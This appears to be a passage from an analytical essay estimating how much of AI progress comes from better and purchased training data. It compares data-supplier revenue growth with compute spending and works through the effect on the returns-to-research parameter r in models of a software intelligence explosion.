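Patel's largest runs were tiny by current standards. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 23.4 billion active parameters (those it uses for any one token), trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 330,000 times as many as each of Patel's largest runs.

Reflection AI tests changes to the data and to the recipe the same way. It trains a series of models of increasing size, up to about 6 billion active parameters, and calculates how much compute the old setup would have needed to match each result. It found little useful signal in models below 0.5 billion. All of Patel's models were probably smaller than that, but a 12x gain is much easier to detect than the roughly 5% changes Reflection AI looks for.

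The gain from filtering could shrink at larger scale. A large model can absorb plenty of mediocre text without much harm, but a small one has little capacity to spare for it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run then has to repeat. Patel's runs were too short for this repetition to matter much. Reflection AI gives its smaller models proportionally less text, so that they repeat it as often as the final model will. Otherwise a strict filter could do well in small tests and badly in the real run.

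The quantity of text has the opposite effect. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, which is enough for Patel's largest runs, but Beam's training run would have had to go through it more than 2,600 times. At that scale, the gain from replacing OpenWebText with a modern collection would be far greater than 12x, because OpenWebText is too small.

The experiment probably understates the value of better methods. Patel's team points out that much of the research on methods aimed to make large training runs work at all, by preventing numerical failures and fitting models into memory. Millidge made a similar point in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026): making a model bigger is easy to try, but getting the expected benefit takes very careful engineering. A model with 300 million parameters rarely runs into these problems, so solving them saves hardly any compute at that size.

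Comparisons at larger scale have mostly found smaller gains from data, but they usually cover one improvement rather than six years of improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reviews a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that used 10^20 to 10^22 operations. They reported a 10x gain for their new dataset, but most older web datasets were within 3x of one another.

Results also vary a lot from test to test. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) projects that a model trained on FineWeb would need 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute to match GPT-3's scores as one trained on the version filtered for educational value. FineWeb's developers found a much larger saving, nearly 90%, on a single exam, although they compared the filtered text with a different collection. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated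 Graph* (2026), a method for choosing text suited to particular tasks gave average gains of 1.27x to 2.42x over other selection methods, and its gain over random selection reached 3.7x on one benchmark.

Data looks much less important when researchers measure progress by how well models predict text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023 without counting better data. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 22,000x for the same period, about 6.5x more. If better data explained the whole difference, it would have produced 19% of the doublings in the 22,000x gain. Other improvements and errors in the extrapolation could also explain the difference, so data's true share could be higher or lower. Predicting a fixed set of Wikipedia articles is also a poor test of data gains, because training a model on thousands of maths problems won't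 make it much better at predicting those articles.

Another reason not to apply the 72% to software progress as a whole is that Patel's 1.57x a year is far below the 3x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining. Over six years, that is 15x compared with 729x, or only about 41% as many doublings. The rest could come from anything the experiment left out, such as better tokenizers, longer inputs or methods that work best at large scale. Data's share of all the progress would be about 29% if none of this missing progress came from data, and 88% if all of it did. Most of the uncertainty about data's share comes from the missing progress, and more small experiments of the same kind wouldn't reduce that uncertainty much.

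### Free text and bought data

Even a precise estimate of data's share of pretraining progress would not show what spending on data achieves. The 12.0x gain came from researchers learning to extract and filter free web pages. Patel's experiment didn't include expert work, licensed material or synthetic text, so its result would have been the same whether AI companies had spent nothing or many billions of dollars on data since 2019.

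Developers mix bought and free data. Reflection AI got its web pages from outside suppliers and from Common Crawl, a free archive. It then used separate filters for maths, code and science, because the standard ones would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text it ended up using. Some pages may be useful only because a supplier collected them and a researcher found a way to keep them. Splitting the gain from such pages between the purchase and the research raises the same problem as splitting the joint gain in Patel's experiment. The 72% estimate therefore covers data gains of all kinds, and the share from bought data could be much lower.

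### Progress after pretraining

None of these experiments cover post-training, where developers spend much of their data budget and where most of the recent progress may have happened. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well the company's models predict held-out text after pretraining. The score (lower is better) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8.

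In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that perplexity on a held-out set hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. This suggests that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. But the held-out set is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period, which may have affected the scores. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but that doesn't show how much of the research was on data.

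Patel thinks data has driven progress in post-training as well. *The sample efficiency black hole* describes reinforcement learning as a way of making synthetic data, in which the developer uses compute to find good attempts at a task and then trains the model on them. Patel argues that a model needs huge numbers of examples from human experts before it succeeds often enough for this to work, and that each skill needs its own examples, even one as narrow as converting old documents into tidy Word files.

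Patel also points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can train on a closed model's answers but can't see its architecture or training tricks, so Patel concludes that data must matter most. This argument is weaker, because a model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its architecture and the compute that went into it. Competitors can copy the resulting skill without copying its causes, so they would catch up quickly whether the original gain came from data or from methods.

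Ho offers some indirect support for Patel's view. Capabilities kept improving over the year before Ho wrote, even though training compute grew little. Methods that help mainly at larger scale can't easily explain that improvement. Better data could, but so could better reinforcement learning methods.

Ho also lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained about 10x in efficiency on difficult science and maths questions, not far short of the 15x that Patel found for six years of pretraining. Nobody seems to have published how much of that 10x came from new tasks and how much from new reinforcement learning methods. Measuring this would require training the same model with old and new methods, on old and new sets of tasks, and counting the compute for every attempt. The AI companies are best placed to do this, since they own most of the tasks.

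## How fast spending on data grows compared with spending on compute

AI companies rarely publish what they pay for data, so most of the evidence comes from their suppliers, which are private companies that choose which revenue figures to announce. Compute spending is easier to track, especially since Anthropic disclosed its costs to sell shares to the public. These figures allow a rough test of Bradley's claim that data spending takes about half as long to double as compute spending.

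### The growth rate that data spend has to beat

Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is 3.8x growth in a year, or a doubling every 6.2 months. To fit Bradley's ratio, data spending would have to double every 3.1 months, or grow nearly 15x a year.

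The bill includes the cost of running Claude for customers, which isn't an input to research. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first period and $5.93 billion in the second. This spending grew 4.9x, doubling every 5.2 months. Data spend would have to grow about 24x a year to match the ratio.

Data spending would not need to grow as fast under other estimates of compute growth. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is also 3x a year. At that pace, data spending would need to double every 3.8 months, or grow 9x a year.

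Compute spending may be speeding up. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than for the first half of the year and up from $433 million in all of 2023. Higher prices could explain some of the increase, since Anthropic buys short-term capacity, which usually costs more per unit, when demand exceeds its long-term contracts.

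OpenAI's plans have changed too often to give a single growth rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gave a forecast of just over $9 billion for training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026, which is growth of about 2x. The Decoder later reported a plan to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. Combining the old figure for 2025 with the new one for 2026 gives growth of about 3.5x in 2026, then about 2x in 2027.

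So data spend has to grow somewhere between 9x and 24x a year. The lower figure is generous to Bradley.

### Zhu and Kang's 88x

Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* gives by far the highest growth rate for data. They based data costs on revenue estimates for major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For compute, they used the reported costs of training top models released in 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. By their estimate, data cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. From 2023 to 2024, they found that data costs grew 88x while compute costs grew 1.3x.

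At those rates, data spending doubled every 1.9 months and compute spending every 32 months, a far bigger gap than Bradley suggested. But Zhu and Kang attribute the 88x growth largely to Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to write and grade training tasks, and don't expect such growth to continue.

Mercor seems too small to have had that effect on a market total. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that its annualised revenue rose from $1 million at the end of 2023 to $34.6 million at the end of 2024. This 35x rise added only $34 million a year. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge from late 2025, gives reported 2024 revenues of $870 million for Scale and more than $1 billion for Surge. Together, the three companies took in about $1.9 billion. If that was 88 times their 2023 total, they earned about $22 million in 2023, which isn't credible because Scale was already a large company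 with hundreds of thousands of workers. The 88x may be an average of the companies' growth rates, in which a tiny firm counts as much as a large one.

The compute figure is also too narrow, because it covers only the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. At the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs made up 12% and 23% of R&D compute spending. OpenAI's R&D compute alone cost more than twice what Scale, Surge and Mercor earned from all their customers.

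Zhu and Kang also compared data and compute costs for two small training runs. MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they estimated $60,000 for 600 annotations and $360 for compute. Data would still have cost more than compute in both cases if the assumed prices were ten times too high. But the ratios depend on people having written the examples, and MiniMax didn't disclose its labelling costs. The ratios also leave out the experiments that came before each run, and they don't measure how fast spending grows.

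### What Mercor's revenue shows

Mercor has released more figures than its rivals, so its growth is the easiest to trace. The company usually quotes a run rate, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The figures below come from Sacra, except the one for September 2025, which Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced.

| Date | Run rate | Doubling time since the previous row |
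| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2023 | $1 million | |
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million | about 2 months |
| September 2025 | $500 million | about 2 months |
| End of 2025 | $760 million | about 6 months |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | about 4 months |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion | 7 to 8 months |

Between September 2025 and June 2026, Mercor's run rate quadrupled, doubling every 4.5 months. Mercor then told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of the year (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*), which would have been a doubling time of about a year. It passed that forecast two months early. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* quotes Foody as reporting $250 million of sales in the latest month, or $3 billion a year.

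A run rate based on one good month can overstate a company's revenue, but Mercor's revenue over longer periods grew about as fast as the run rates suggest. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That implies revenue of about $361 million for 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to $1.23 billion a year, 3.4 times as much, and the midpoints of the two periods are nine months apart, so revenue was doubling about every five months. 茄子 reports the 70% as year-on-year growth, which would mean a doubling time of almost 16 months, but the figure compares half a year with a full one.

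All these figures are gross revenue. Mercor pays its contractors 60% to 70% of what it receives from customers, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Gross revenue is the right measure of data spending because customers pay for the experts' time as well as Mercor's cut.

Makers of foundation models accounted for 91% of revenue in the first half of 2026, but Foody says growth has since accelerated as other businesses have started to evaluate and train their own models. Some of the rise from $2 billion to $3 billion therefore came from customers other than frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

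### Mercor's rivals

Handshake, a job site for students, started selling expert data in early 2025. *Feeding the machine* gives a run rate of $150 million for that November. The run rate reached about $550 million by January 2026 and nearly $1 billion by April, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?*.

Growth of 3.7x in two months looks suspicious. The later figures are gross revenue, and a company that pays 60% to 70% of its revenue to contractors would keep $165 million to $220 million out of $550 million. The November figure may well have been net of those payments, in which case most of the apparent growth comes from comparing net revenue with gross.

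From January to April the run rate doubled about every three and a half months, which would just meet the lowest threshold. But that pace doesn't seem to have lasted. At the end of August, Handshake's chief executive still put the business at about $1 billion, with $2 billion in sight, according to Huxiu's *Handshake AI业务一年从零增长至10亿美元收入，转型成AI训练数据服务商* (2026). From January to August, the doubling time was about eight months.

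Inc. Russia reported that Micro1, a smaller competitor, went from $100 million to $500 million gross in eight months of 2026. That is a doubling every 3.4 months. New suppliers also keep appearing. Ooak, which licenses corporate data and builds simulated offices for training AI, passed $100 million in annualised revenue by December 2026, according to Shao (2026), *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*.

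The older companies appear from public information to have grown more slowly. Scale expected its revenue to rise from $870 million in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025, which would have meant doubling every ten months. Then Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, and other AI companies moved their business elsewhere. Scale later told The Verge that its data business had nine-figure revenue, so less than $1 billion. Surge reportedly had $1 billion in revenue in 2024, but no later figure is public. Turing, a former staffing agency that moved into training data, saw demand jump after the Scale deal but has disclosed less about its revenue than Mercor.

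Growth looks slower when the older firms are counted along with the newer ones. Mercor, Handshake and micro1 had a combined run rate of about $1.4 billion around the start of 2026 and $4.5 billion by the autumn, doubling about every six months. If Scale and Surge stayed at their 2024 level of about $1.9 billion between them, the five firms' total would have grown from $3.3 billion to $6.4 billion in ten months, a doubling time of more than ten months. For the total to have grown at even 9x a year, Scale and Surge would have had to grow more than eightfold in those ten months, to about $16 billion.

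### Budgets and market totals

A few reports give figures for what AI developers spend on data. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions an OpenAI budget of $500 million a year for acquiring training data, which the company expected to shrink in later years. The forecast's age is unclear, and it may predate the rush for expert data. Barber and Denain cite a news report that, as of September 2025, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, quotes a 2025 figure from TIME magazine of roughly $1 billion a year spent by each major developer on human-made data.

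These are single figures, so we can't calculate a growth rate from them, but they give an idea of scale. Anthropic's compute bill from July 2025 to June 2026 was about $14 billion. If it spent $1 billion on environments over roughly the same period, it spent about $14 on compute for every dollar on environments. That ratio is within Greenblatt's guess of 10 to 20, though counting other kinds of data would lower it.

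Estimates of the whole market differ widely. *Feeding the machine* estimates that AI companies spent over $10 billion on data in 2025, with about five companies accounting for most of it. In *A Stargate for Data*, from mid-2026, the AI researcher Will DePue put the total at roughly $7 billion a year. Comparing the two doesn't give a reliable growth rate, because it would imply that the market shrank by almost a third while Mercor's revenue multiplied.

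The figures more likely differ because they measure different things. DePue counts money paid to vendors and leaves out the AI companies' internal work, while The Verge's figure covers the companies' total spending. The Verge warns that its figure relies on rough estimates from investors and industry insiders because no good statistics exist. Some of those people benefit if the market looks big. The Verge's figure also implies about $2 billion for each of the five main buyers, double TIME's figure for the same year.

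Even so, the totals are good enough to test the ratio. If vendors' revenue had grown 15x in a year to reach $7 billion, it would have been under $500 million in mid-2025, but Scale and Surge alone earned almost four times that in 2024. Growth from the $1.9 billion that Scale, Surge and Mercor earned in 2024 to DePue's $7 billion was about 1.9x a year, or slower if other vendors had much revenue in 2024. Using The Verge's $10 billion for 2025 instead gives 5x in a year, which overstates growth because it compares three suppliers' revenue with everything AI companies spent. Both rates are well below 9x.

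### DePue's forecast and Greenblatt's objection

DePue expects data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. That is a little under four doublings from $7 billion in mid-2026, or about one a year. Compute spending has recently doubled every five to eight months, so even this very bullish forecast has data spending growing more slowly than compute spending has recently. If data spending instead grew 15x a year, it would reach $100 billion by the middle of 2027 and about $1.5 trillion by the middle of 2028.

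DePue also predicts that developers will come to invest equally in data and compute, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's largest compute contracts will average $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, which is about the size of the entire data market forecast for 2030. Data spending could catch up only if it grew faster than compute spending for years, or if growth in compute spending slowed sharply. OpenAI's plan to double its training costs in 2027, after faster growth in 2026, hints that compute growth could slow.

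Greenblatt thinks that direct spending on data isn't very large or growing very fast compared with what developers spend on researchers and especially on experiment compute. Greenblatt estimates that AI progress would have been less than 25% slower if each company had held its spending on expert-made data at about $100 million a year. One of Greenblatt's reasons is that Anthropic's models keep improving at mathematics and cybersecurity, although the company doesn't appear to hire many mathematicians or security experts to label data.

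DePue interprets much the same facts in the opposite way, attributing OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to dedicated teams that collect data and build tasks for those subjects. Both views could be right if the teams consist mostly of researchers who use AI models to make tasks, with few payments to outside experts.

The accounts support Greenblatt on the size of data spending. The suppliers' revenue has grown too fast to be fairly described as "not growing very fast" in ordinary terms, but it may well have grown no faster than spending on compute. The 25% figure is a judgement about how much data purchases matter, and revenue figures can't test it.

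### Why suppliers' growth misleads

The most obvious problem is that Mercor's growth started from a low base. When its annualized revenue was a few million dollars, it could double every two months because one large contract was enough. At $3 billion, doubling it again would require customers to spend another $3 billion a year.

A data supplier can also grow by taking business from rivals. When other AI companies pulled work from Scale after its deal with Meta, demand at Handshake tripled overnight, although the AI companies had not tripled their budgets. After a security breach at Mercor in March 2026, Meta suspended its work with the company, and some of that money presumably went to competitors. Journalists write about whichever supplier is growing fastest at the time, so a collection of news stories will overstate the growth of the market.

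Adding up suppliers' revenues introduces a different error, double-counting, because suppliers buy from one another. Mercor moved into AI data in early 2024, when Scale asked it for 1,200 software engineers. An AI company's payment for their work would appear in Scale's revenue, and the part Scale passed on would appear again in Mercor's. Similarly, established data providers asked Handshake for its experts before Handshake began selling to AI companies directly.

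The shift to in-house work that Barber and Denain heard about has the opposite effect, because suppliers' revenue doesn't include what a developer pays its own experts to write tasks. Developers bring this work in-house partly to avoid suppliers' margins and keep their training priorities secret. In-house spending could hide a lot of growth, but probably not enough to reach the 9x that the most generous version of the ratio requires. If suppliers' revenue doubled in a year while in-house spending rose from nothing to equal that doubled revenue, total data spending would have grown 4x, less than half of what is required.

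Some of the growth in spending probably reflects higher prices rather than more data. Surge paid its workers around $30 an hour, while Mercor's experts have averaged more than $85, and Lu reports rates above $500 for some specialists. Micro1 also sells some of the same datasets to several customers, which raises total spending without adding new data.

### Doubling times compared

The first three rows show compute, and the other rows show data. The last column gives the doubling time that data spending would need in order to fit Bradley's ratio.

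| Source | What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Does it fit the ratio? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom's Hardware | Anthropic's compute, all uses | first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 3.8x | 6.2 months | Data needs 3.1 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Anthropic's training, research and internal use | first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 4.9x | 5.2 months | Data needs 2.6 months |
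| Epoch AI | OpenAI's compute | recent trend | 3x | 7.6 months | Data needs 3.8 months |
| Zhu and Kang | Data-labelling companies | 2023 to 2024 | 88x | 1.9 months | Yes, but not credible as a market total |
| Sacra | Mercor | end of 2024 to end of 2025 | 22x | 2.7 months | Yes, for one young company |
| *Feeding the machine*, Sacra | Mercor | September 2025 to June 2026 | 6.3x | 4.5 months | No |
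| Sacra | Mercor | June to October 2026 | about 3x | 7 to 8 months | No |
| Inc. Russia | Micro1 | eight months of 2026 | 11x | 3.4 months | Only against OpenAI's compute |
| ZDNet Korea, Huxiu | Handshake | January to August 2026 | 2.8x | about 8 months | No |
| *Feeding the machine* | Scale, as forecast | 2024 to 2025 | 2.3x | 10 months | No |
| *Feeding the machine*, DePue | Known supplier revenue to market total | 2024 to mid-2026 | 1.9x | about 13 months | No |
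| DePue | All suppliers, as forecast | mid-2026 to 2030 | about 2x | about 12 months | No |
| Lu | Data collection and labelling, as forecast | 2024 to 2030 | 1.3x | 33 months | No |

The last forecast comes from a market-research firm and covers the whole data-labelling industry, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers. Of the rest, only small or very young companies grew fast enough to fit the ratio, and Mercor's growth fell below that rate once it was large. Across the market, spending on data has probably grown 2x to 5x a year since 2024, compared with 3x to 5x for compute. Those ranges are consistent with data spending growing as fast as compute spending or somewhat slower.

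Bradley's ratio could still hold for a particular kind of data or a particular company. Spending on RL environments was tiny before reasoning models arrived in late 2024, so it could easily have grown 15x in a year while total data spending grew far less. Data spending could have grown similarly fast at a developer that began buying expert data late. Checking this would require the AI companies' own accounts, and Anthropic's published figures list compute separately but not data.

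## Adding data spend to the growth model

Data spend can enter the growth model either by raising software efficiency directly, as better algorithms do, or as an input to research, alongside researchers' labour and experiment compute. With the same starting figures, modelling a direct effect can lower r by two thirds, while treating data as a research input lowers it by about a tenth.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include data in their equations as a direct input to AI capabilities. They leave it out when they estimate r, and note that there are hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. The calculations below use assumed values for data, so they illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

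### The estimate without data

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models by comparing software progress with the growth of OpenAI's research inputs since late 2022. They gave growth rates in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 means growth by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3x, a year.

| Quantity | Growth rate (natural log) | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0x |
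| Compute spending | 1.3 | 3.7x |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3x |

To combine staff and compute into a single research input, Ho and Whitfill needed the elasticity of each, meaning the percentage by which research input rises when staff or compute rises by 1%. They estimated these from OpenAI's budget. In 2024 the company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which gives compute a 59% share. A more careful count, which included equity pay and left out staff who don't do research, gave about 75%. They used the average, 0.67, as compute's elasticity. Budget shares are a reasonable guide to elasticities if a company spends its money well. If an extra dollar of compute did more for research than an extra dollar of salaries, the company would buy more compute until the two dollars did equally well.

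The calculation is then short:

growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

This is so close to the threshold of 1 that it hardly favours either outcome. Cunningham and colleagues get exactly 1 by assuming that software efficiency and research input both triple every year.

But an r of 0.96 applies only if labour and compute both grow as software improves. In a software intelligence explosion, experiment compute stays fixed, so doubling labour raises research input by a factor of only 2^0.33, or 1.26. Ho and Whitfill therefore multiply r by labour's share, one third, which cuts it to 0.32. At that level, progress would slow down quickly after automation.

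The estimate also depends on how fast software has progressed. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who puts past progress at around 10x a year, expected this faster rate to raise estimates of r several-fold. In this formula it only doubles r, to about 2.0, because 10x is roughly two triplings. Even 2.0 may be too high, because progress may have reached 10x a year only recently and research inputs have also sped up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Holding experiment compute fixed lowers r from 2.0 to about 0.67.

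Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by the number of published papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports their central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI, with 90% intervals that reach as low as 0.4 and as high as 3.2. So credible starting values for r fall both above and below 1, even before subtracting the effect of data.

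### Data as a direct multiplier

Let S be software efficiency, which the basic equation called A, and keep A for algorithms alone. With data spend D as a direct multiplier, the model is:

S = A × D^θ

The exponent θ is the elasticity of software efficiency with respect to data spend. If θ is 0.3, spending 1% more on data raises software efficiency by about 0.3%. In growth rates, the equation becomes:

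growth of S = growth of A + θ × growth of D

Research now produces only A, so r is the growth of A divided by the growth of research input. Suppose data spending produced two thirds of past software progress. That fraction is close to the best estimate of data's share of pretraining progress, but using it here assumes that developers paid for all of the data gains. Data then accounts for 0.73 of the 1.1 growth in software, and algorithms account for 0.37. Dividing 0.37 by the growth of research input, 1.15, gives an r of 0.32.

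Data gains that came from research belong in A. If developers bought half of the data gains and the other half came from research, purchases account for one third of all progress and r is 0.64.

| Share of past progress bought with data | r, software at 3x a year | r, software at 10x a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| One third | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| Two thirds | 0.32 | 0.67 |

In each column, r equals its starting value multiplied by the share of past progress that didn't come from buying data. A starting r of 2.0 falls below 1 if data purchases explain more than half of past progress. A starting r of 0.96 is already below 1, so progress slows even without counting data purchases, and counting them makes the slowdown steeper.

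The correction matters most for forecasts in which r starts only modestly above 1. Chan and colleagues average the paper-based estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months software is improving ten times as fast as at the start. If developers had bought just one third of past progress, r would be 0.92. With λ unchanged, each doubling would take about 8% longer than the last, and software progress would never become ten times as fast.

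It also raises the threshold in a test that Cunningham and colleagues propose. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude, which is probably too high. Even that gain, spread over the 16 points of progress since early 2025, is only about 9% per point. The 15% threshold assumes an r of 1. It would be 23% if r were two thirds, and 46% if r were one third.

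Software that doesn't learn from data offers one way to estimate r without bought data. Forethought cites central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Both are above 1, so returns to research can be high without data. However, neither kind of program is much like a language model, and the two estimates are far enough apart to suggest that r can vary widely between fields.

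### Data as a research input

The alternative is to leave software efficiency as a single quantity and put data inside the research input F, with labour L and experiment compute K:

F = L^a × K^b × D^c

The exponents add up to 1, and each equals that input's share of spending. Suppose data takes 10% of the R&D budget, and labour and compute divide the other 90% as before. If data spend grows twice as fast as compute, at a rate of 2.6, then:

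growth of research input = 0.9 × 1.15 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 1.30

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.30 = 0.85

With software progress of 10x a year, r falls from 2.0 to 1.8. Data's share is probably below 10%. Greenblatt guesses that developers spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, which would put data at about 3% to 6% of a budget divided this way. At 5%, r would be 0.90.

Some data works like a research input. For example, a team might buy a set of graded tasks to test whether a new training method works. But Forethought points out that researchers can reuse the same data across experiments, so running more experiments doesn't require buying more data. When a developer buys thousands of expert solutions to train its next model, the multiplier is a better description, because the solutions improve that model directly, whether or not anyone learns anything from them.

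### Why the results differ so much

Data's importance depends on the share of past progress that developers bought (two thirds) in the multiplier model, but on the share of R&D spending that went to data (a tenth) in the research-input model. No budget share could bring r in the research-input model down to 0.32, since even a developer that spent its whole R&D budget on data would have an r of 1.1 ÷ 2.6, or 0.42.

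The two shares are also hard to reconcile. If two thirds of past progress came from data spend that grew at 2.6, θ is 0.28. Spending 1% more on data then raises software efficiency by 0.28%, while 1% more research raises it by 0.32% in the long run. A developer in that position should spend almost as much on data as on all of its research, but developers seem to spend a tenth as much or less.

Developers may be spending too little on data, perhaps because suppliers can't produce good tasks any faster or because rivals can copy the results. DePue's prediction that data spending will catch up with compute spending fits that explanation. But it seems more likely that the data developers bought didn't account for two thirds of their progress, since that figure comes from an experiment on free text.

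If the 10% budget share is a good guide to what data contributes, the multiplier model implies that data spending bought about 20% of past progress, which makes r for algorithms 0.76. The research-input model also gives 0.76 if data spending stops growing, because only 90% of the research input can still grow (0.9 × 0.85). The two models therefore give the same result when they use the same figure for data's importance. Most of the gap between 0.32 and 0.85 comes from different assumptions about how much past progress data spending bought, which is an empirical question, and the rest comes from whether data spending keeps growing.

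### What the doubling time changes

In the multiplier model, Bradley's short doubling time for data spend has no effect on r. Faster growth in an input usually means that more of the progress should be attributed to it, but in this model the share of progress due to data determines the amount to subtract, however fast the spending grew.

Faster growth in spending does change θ. Software growth of 1.1 a year is about 1.6 doublings, and two thirds of that is a little over one doubling. If data spend grew at the same rate as compute, it doubled 1.9 times a year, and each doubling of spend produced 0.56 of a doubling in software efficiency. If it grew twice as fast, at 3.8 doublings a year, each one produced only 0.28 of a doubling.

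The table shows the effect in both models when software improves 3x a year, assuming that developers bought two thirds of past progress in the multiplier model and that data takes 10% of the budget in the research-input model.

| Growth of data spend per year | θ in the multiplier model | r in the multiplier model | r in the research-input model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 1.06 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
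| 3.7x, the same as compute | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 13x, half compute's doubling time | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.85 |

In the research-input model, r depends directly on the growth rate of data spend. Adding data raises r if data spend grows more slowly than the average of the other inputs, and lowers r if it grows faster. At 2x a year, the low end of what suppliers' revenue suggests, adding data raises r from 0.96 to 1.00, because the total research input has grown more slowly than labour and compute alone.

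The 2x row also gives a reason to doubt the two-thirds assumption. A θ of 1.06 means that doubling the data budget more than doubles software efficiency, even with no improvement in algorithms. If that were true, companies would have had a very strong incentive to increase their data budgets much faster than they did. The slow growth in data spend is therefore evidence that developers bought less than two-thirds of their progress with data.

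Bradley's first change, separating algorithmic gains from gains from data, can thus lower r a lot. The second change, giving data its own faster growth trend, lowers r only a little or not at all. That trend matters more for what happens to data after AI systems take over research.

### Three futures for data

An estimate of r based on past progress reflects a period when budgets were growing quickly. In the multiplier model, future progress depends on whether data spend stops growing, keeps rising with company budgets, or is replaced by AI-generated data. The comparison below uses Bradley's growth rate for data and at first ignores the limit from experiment compute. It again assumes that developers bought two thirds of past progress.

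Suppose first that data spend is *frozen*. D becomes a constant, and software efficiency rises only as fast as algorithms improve. The r for algorithms is 0.32 in the slow case (software progress of 3x a year) and 0.67 in the fast case (10x a year). Both are below 1, so progress slows down in both cases. Holding D constant is slightly too pessimistic, because the stock of data would still grow.

If data spend instead keeps *growing exponentially*, it steadily improves software from outside the feedback loop. In the slow case, data adds 0.73 a year to the growth of software. That growth adds artificial researchers, who produce 0.32 times as much further growth, which adds more researchers, and so on. The total is 0.73 × (1 + 0.32 + 0.32² + …) = 0.73 ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 1.08. Software growth would settle at about 2.9x a year, almost the same as before automation.

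The same calculation in the fast case gives 1.54 ÷ (1 − 0.67), or 4.6, which is 100x a year. That would be dramatic, but it is steady growth rather than an explosion because the speed stops rising. It also could not last, because data spend would have to keep growing 13x a year, which would take it from DePue's estimate of $7 billion a year to $17 trillion after three years. If the growth rate of data budgets halved, software would settle at 10x a year, which is no faster than in the fast case today.

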